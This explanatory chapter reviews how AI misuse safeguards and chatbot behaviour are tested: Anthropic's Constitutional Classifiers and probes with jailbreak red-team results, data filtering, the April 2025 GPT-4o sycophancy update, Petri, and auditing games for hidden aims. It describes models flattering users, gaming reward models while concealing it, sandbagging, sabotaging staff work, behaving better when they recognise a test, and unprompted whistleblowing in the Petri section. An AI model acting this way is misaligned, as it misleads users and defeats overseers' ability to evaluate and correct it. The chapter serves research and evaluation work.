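- Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
- Account monitoring looks for customers who keep setting off the classifiers, so that staff can investigate or ban them.
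- Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for customers the company has checked.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a review by an AI governance research organisation, adds evaluation before release. Evaluation informs the decision to release a model and the design of its safeguards, but doesn't block anything itself. The review sets out limitations and research priorities for each of these practices.

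Using several filters helps most when they miss different requests. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% still get through.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Refusal training often fails against a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic built classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. Universal jailbreaks matter most because an amateur would need reliable answers at many steps of a complicated project.

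The method works like this:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announcement, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software makes the examples more varied by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks.
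4. Engineers train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, adding harmless examples so that the classifiers don't block too much.

When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

Chatbots display an answer while the model is still producing it, so the answer classifier can't wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training minimises

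loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions of *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ).

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*, and *L* grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. The λ term helps stop the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

The system can't undo a cut-off. If successive estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer stops at 0.7 and the later 0.2 makes no difference. Training therefore gradually replaces *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far, which penalises the classifier for a false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

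### What the classifiers blocked

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter for prizes of up to $15,000, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got all ten with a single method, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unfiltered one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it unusable as a product.

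Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers to block help with chemical weapons and tested them on a set of artificial jailbreak attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, few enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the increase held and every extra refusal was a mistake, the classifiers would wrongly block 3,800 conversations per million. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so students and chemists would face a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

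The figure of 3,800 applies only to the filter for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, or 17,400 per million.

As with the boilers, most alarms will be false when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are real attempts to get help with a chemical weapon. A filter that caught 95% of these and wrongly blocked 0.38% of the rest would block nine or ten real attempts and about 3,800 harmless conversations, so only about one block in 400 would be correct. This can still be reasonable, because wrongly blocking a question usually does little harm and a chemical attack could kill many people, but a company can't treat everyone its filter blocks as a suspect.

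The researchers also used a sample of prompts from the prize competition to measure what each layer contributed. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, the request classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. These prompts came from people trying to get around refusal training, so it may work better against people who simply ask.

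### Reading the model's internal signals

Running another language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reduced it by reusing calculations the chatbot has already made. As the chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm with the same formula as Epic's first sepsis model.

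By one calculation, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is awkward because the label describes the whole conversation. A harmful conversation can begin with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat the greeting as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by

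weight = e^total / (sum of e^total over all positions).

If the total is −2 at the greeting and 3 at the dangerous passage, the greeting gets less than 1% of the weight. In a harmless conversation, the same formula gives the most weight to the probe's worst false alarm.

Google has developed probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a simple version that averages the score over the whole text. Anthropic trains its probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to stop an answer.

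In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. This classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. The system then combines the two results:

final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total.

Suppose the probe's total is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −3 (5%). The final total is −0.25 (44%), so the classifier has lowered the probe's estimate. The combination works well because a probe and a separate classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

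The table compares four filter designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Refusals per million real queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers screened separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 730 |
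| Request and answer screened together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 500 |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than that of the earlier design in the table, and higher than those of the other two designs.

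The evidence for better security is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. Even at that rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' skill and the model behind the filter also varied between tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but after substantial effort, experts outside the prize programme found some for the design with two classifiers.

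Anthropic measured the final refusal rate by running the system silently on real traffic for a month, much as a hospital can run a sepsis model without showing staff its alerts. This gives a good estimate of how often the system would interrupt customers, but it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the system missed.

### Outside tests

As with defences for image classifiers, a fair test requires attackers who adapt to the defence. In February 2025 Anthropic opened its chemical-weapons filter to the public for a week, and about 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get past it. The filter held for five days. Then four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of whom used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the test was easier than a real attack, because a grading program told participants when an answer was good enough and staff did not update the filter during the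 week.

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. The times differed partly because the testers could use a publicly known weakness against the older system but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

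Time is a useful measure because it shows how much harder a safeguard makes an attack, even if the attack eventually succeeds. But the comparison covers only two systems and one kind of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found much weaker protection in some other systems and subjects, and it got past the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026 it reported that an automated method could still get past those of the best-defended systems. The tests also don't show whether the answers counted as successes are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

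Attackers are more likely to get past safeguards if they can keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Even a 4.4% chance per attempt would grow to 36% over ten attempts if each were independent (1 − 0.956¹⁰ = 0.36). Account monitoring can reduce this advantage, because someone who sets off the filter nine times before succeeding gives the company nine chances to notice. Monitoring works less well against someone who spreads the attempts over several accounts or practises on another system.

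### Removing the knowledge

A company can monitor accounts and run classifiers only while it controls the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the classifiers and remove the refusal training with little computing power, and the developer can't recall the copies. Data filtering is more promising for open-weight models because it is meant to leave them with no dangerous knowledge to uncover.

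In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on filtered text. A quick search flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In one version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those about harmless biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

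The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

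The filtered models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas people can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

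Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic, helped with this, but no combination of techniques resisted every attack. Adding false information about biology to the training text gave no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

Results are less encouraging for models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering was effective and selective in open protein models, but "not necessarily durable" against further training. Filtering that works for a language model therefore may not work for other kinds of model.

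Filtering training data is also hard to do well at full scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists difficulties including cost, filter mistakes, the many languages of internet text and cultural bias in judging what is harmful. A developer who finds a mistake may have to train the model again, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such training experiments are expensive and slow to give results. A safeguard classifier is easier to correct, so a company that keeps control of its model has good reason to rely more on classifiers, but developers of open-weight models do not have that option.

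### Do chatbots help novices?

Filters can prevent only as much harm as unfiltered models would cause. The best test so far comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use leading chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

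Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though this could be due to chance, and it got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have given no help or a substantial amount.

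Language models help much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. The UK AI Security Institute found that language models raised a non-expert's odds of writing a workable laboratory plan 4.7-fold. Carrying out a plan also takes manual skill, and in the laboratory trial both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

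The trial suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist. It provides little evidence about how much they would help a trained biologist with bad intentions, and today's models are considerably better. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Motivation may explain both the heavier use and the success, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

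### How much misuse have the filters prevented?

Nobody has run the same trial with filtered and unfiltered chatbots, which would show how much of the help a filter removes. Sharma and colleagues offered a rough calculation as an illustration. The most successful attacker of their prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone needs such an answer at each of ten steps and has a 60% chance each time, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation probably overstates the protection, because a method that works on one question often works on the next, and a partial answer may be enough.

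Developers are trying to make this reasoning more rigorous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument from test results to the remaining risk of misuse. Some developers have begun to explore similar methods, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A safety case makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but it still depends on estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model and how much they could do without it.

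Developers' threat reports provide some evidence from real use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and had banned the accounts. The group had already broken into a few of its targets. Monitoring can therefore interrupt misuse, but such reports cover only what a company detected and chose to publish, and they don't show whether the people it banned carried on with another model.

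Avoiding a filter by switching to another model is getting easier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If biology follows the same pattern, a filter on a closed model may delay a determined person's access to a given level of help by less than a year. The delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable software or improve controls on dangerous materials. A filter can also stop people who lack the skill or patience to run an open-weight model themselves.

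The attack tests provide evidence at levels 1 and 2, and the refusal rates on real traffic reach level 4. The laboratory trial is closest to level 3, but it tested chatbots without filters. Testers found weaknesses, and developers responded with safeguards that are cheaper and, in the best-protected systems, much harder to defeat. No study has measured a reduction in attacks or injuries, and the filters can't stop someone who switches to a capable model without them.

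## Testing chatbots for harmful behaviour: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Safeguard classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, but a chatbot can also harm an ordinary user by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse bad ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened.

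In the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

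OpenAI finishes a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate each reply, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. In simplified form,

total reward = sum over all signals of [ weight × rating ].

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the individual scores are the same but the flattering reply has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68, so training teaches the model to flatter.

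The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had at first explained the mistake more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

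OpenAI uses a thumbs-up as a proxy label for a good reply, much as the health-risk score used medical costs as a proxy for illness. People often click it because a reply is good, but they may also click it because the reply is pleasant.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model offline on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. It then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it.

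This live comparison was poorly suited to finding the fault. It measured clicks on the same buttons, choices between replies, and how much people used the product. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process.

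OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed sycophancy for a while but had not told these testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good scores and released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

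A vague feeling is a weak reason to cancel a release, and testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out fine. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days to check whether the doubt was justified. Staff could have written a hundred prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs and counted how often the old and new models endorsed them. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy.

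The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring in live use therefore led to a quick response, but only after the public had been using the model for several days.

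### New tests for release

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults of behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when other scores looked good. For GPT-5, released that August, it also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

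The live figures are more useful because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. If the live measurement relied on a similar score, it could miss the other kinds.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in mental distress. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results in three areas. The last two columns of the table show the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard on a set of difficult conversations.

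| Area | Fall in unwanted replies in live use | Fall by clinicians' ratings | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the figures are not directly comparable. The clinicians also disagreed with one another about 23% to 29% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Still, they knew the subject, and their ratings show a clear improvement over GPT-4o.

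The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would usually score higher on such tests even if it were no better overall, because it would make different mistakes. The live figures avoid this problem, but OpenAI produced them itself using its own definition of an unwanted reply.

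OpenAI said it would make tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, a standard part of safety testing for future models. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users that spring, and of that number, 0.07% is 350,000 people and 0.15% is 750,000.

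These estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.05% of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.14% of all users, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could greatly change its figures and that it might revise them.

The figures show how many people a bad reply could reach, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they already feel desperate.

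### Better replies and fewer people harmed

A lower rate of unwanted replies means ChatGPT now follows OpenAI's guidelines more often. To show that fewer people come to harm, researchers would also need to know what users did after the conversation, because someone might ignore a bad reply or not call a helpline after a good one.

In early 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and given people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs,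 announced three more suits, including one about a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

These are allegations by one side. A trial could establish whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, and the evidence could reveal what OpenAI knew about the risks. But lawsuits can't show whether the October update reduced the number of deaths, because most harm never leads to a lawsuit and a case may reach court years after the conversations.

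A randomised release would give better evidence. OpenAI already compares models by giving them to different groups of users, so it could introduce a safer model to some groups earlier than others. If serious harm affected 10 in a million users during the study and the safer model halved that rate, researchers would need about 4.7 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but researchers would have to link conversations to medical records or surveys, which raises serious privacy problems. Withholding a model that seemed safer would also be hard to justify, so the study would have to fit within the few weeks of a normal gradual release.

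### One model tests another

Fixed test questions can miss faults that appear only after a long conversation, and people can't hold enough conversations to cover every way a model might misbehave. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses language models to do much of this testing. An auditor model talks to the target, which is the model researchers want to test, and a judge model scores the conversation.

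1. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to investigate. It might ask the auditor to play a user who becomes increasingly convinced that aircraft are following them.
2. The auditor plans the conversation and invents the surroundings, such as a company, its emails and the software tools that the target can use.
3. The auditor sends messages and adapts to the replies. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
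4. The judge scores the finished transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception, flattery and encouragement of delusions.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and improves the instructions.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. GPT-4o had one of the worst overall scores for bad behaviour, at over 0.4, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best, at about 0.15. This is useful outside evidence that OpenAI's newer model behaved better, but Anthropic is a competitor, and its judgement of its own model deserves some caution.

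The second version made such comparisons fairer by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports 362 conversations with each target model and three scores for each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, and both did better than the other models. Because the scores depend on how many of the instructions tempt the model to misbehave, they can be used to rank models but not to measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

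Reading the transcripts can reveal more than the scores do. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for supposed wrongdoing, even when it was as harmless as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A researcher who looked only at how often models reported wrongdoing could have mistaken these reports for good judgement.

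Researchers can check an auditor by planting faults in models and seeing whether it finds them. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts. People still had to read these transcripts, so the tool only reduced their work.

Anthropic has since used Petri to test every new Claude model. It has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that Anthropic no longer controls a test that compares its models with competitors' models. The UK AI Security Institute helps develop the tool, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

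### The search for a planted aim

Talking to a model may not reveal an aim it has learned to hide. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such an aim. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that guide training by predicting how highly people will rate a reply. They also trained it to conceal this aim. The aim was an extreme version of ChatGPT's fault, because the model sought high ratings at its users' expense. For example, it recommended bottled water too often.

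Anthropic gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. Three of the four found the aim. The successful teams could examine the model's internal signals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Because only one team lacked this access, the difference could also have come from skill or luck.

One tool for examining internal signals is a sparse autoencoder. A single number in a language model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, so the autoencoder rewrites the whole list *a* as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

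*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training minimises the error in rebuilding *a* plus a penalty on the size of the *f* values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a pattern to work out what it represents. If a pattern linked to getting high scores from a reward model is active during ordinary advice, they can test their suspicion in conversation with the chatbot.

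Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents with similar tools. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often failing because it settled on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts would succeed about as often (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43) if someone always recognised the right answer. So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or pooling lost some correct answers. Anthropic had developed the agents on this puzzle, so they might do worse on a new one.

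### AuditBench

A method that finds one planted aim might fail on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it using one of two methods, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

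An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
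| Choosing the first words of the reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Reading Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools take the model out of its usual role or write part of its response for it. In one case, the researchers had trained a model to give only praise to Anthropic's researchers. When one of the tools made the model write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then discovered the favouritism. These tools worked well only when another model wrote many varied prompts for the agent; otherwise, they did no better than ordinary chat.

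Tools that read internal signals helped with some models. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs that found the bias from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but the best chat tools found it in 15 in 16. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that used internal signals did slightly worse on average than chat alone. The agents in this study had no access to the training data, which had been important in the earlier game.

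Tools often produced the right clue, but the agents didn't use it. The autoencoder found patterns related to the format of programming tests in a model that cheated on them, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Clinicians in the trial of heat maps similarly followed biased models despite the maps. By contrast, when a model was shifted towards honesty, it admitted to faults it didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

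The hardest models were those trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even these results may be optimistic, since Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a deliberately planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that emerges naturally.

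The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In its own auditing game, the institute found no single reliable way to detect it. Methods that read internal signals were useful but easily confused. Further training on the task could reveal a model's real ability, but outside testers often lack the access to train it.

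### Models that recognise a test

A hidden aim is hardest to find if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Some models recognise tests, so a good score may be weak evidence of how they treat real users. Anthropic trained three models that sabotaged its staff's work in internal use but generally behaved normally elsewhere, which showed that a fault can depend on the setting.

Researchers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning or replies that it may be in a test. Anthropic reports such remarks in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them often enough to complicate comparisons with other models. The count misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it, so for Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, Anthropic's researchers also suppressed internal signals associated with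 recognising a test. Bad behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests, which suggests that awareness had improved the results.

The effect on a test score can be estimated if a model behaves perfectly in tests it recognises and normally in the rest:

true rate of bad behaviour = observed rate / (1 − share of tests recognised).

If testers observe bad behaviour in 2% of conversations, and the model recognises half of them as tests and behaves well in those, the true rate is 4%. If it recognises 95%, the true rate is 40%. This calculation is of limited use because nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises without saying so.

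Researchers can also make the tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its revised instructions include more background and less obvious traps. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. For most models, bad behaviour remained about as common as before. This is mildly reassuring, because bad behaviour would probably have risen if the models had been behaving well only when they noticed a test. But several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative because they missed the less obvious opportunities to do so.

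Tests designed to be realistic are still easy to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that test conversations about programming could pass for real ones only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised this rate to 32.8%, and the models cheated about as often as before. The third version of Petri has an add-on that uses the same idea.

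Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of a fault, because a model that misbehaves under observation may well do so in private. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model has no fault, especially if the model often mentions being tested. Measuring real conversations avoids most of this problem, but it can detect a fault only after the fault has reached users. These limits do not excuse the failure of April 2025, because ChatGPT flattered people openly and a simple test would probably have exposed the fault.

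OpenAI's figures from live use reach level 4, while its offline scores and the searches for planted behaviours are level 1. In April 2025 some testers noticed something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it only after monitoring and user complaints. Its later models give fewer unwanted replies, but no study has measured whether fewer people come to harm.
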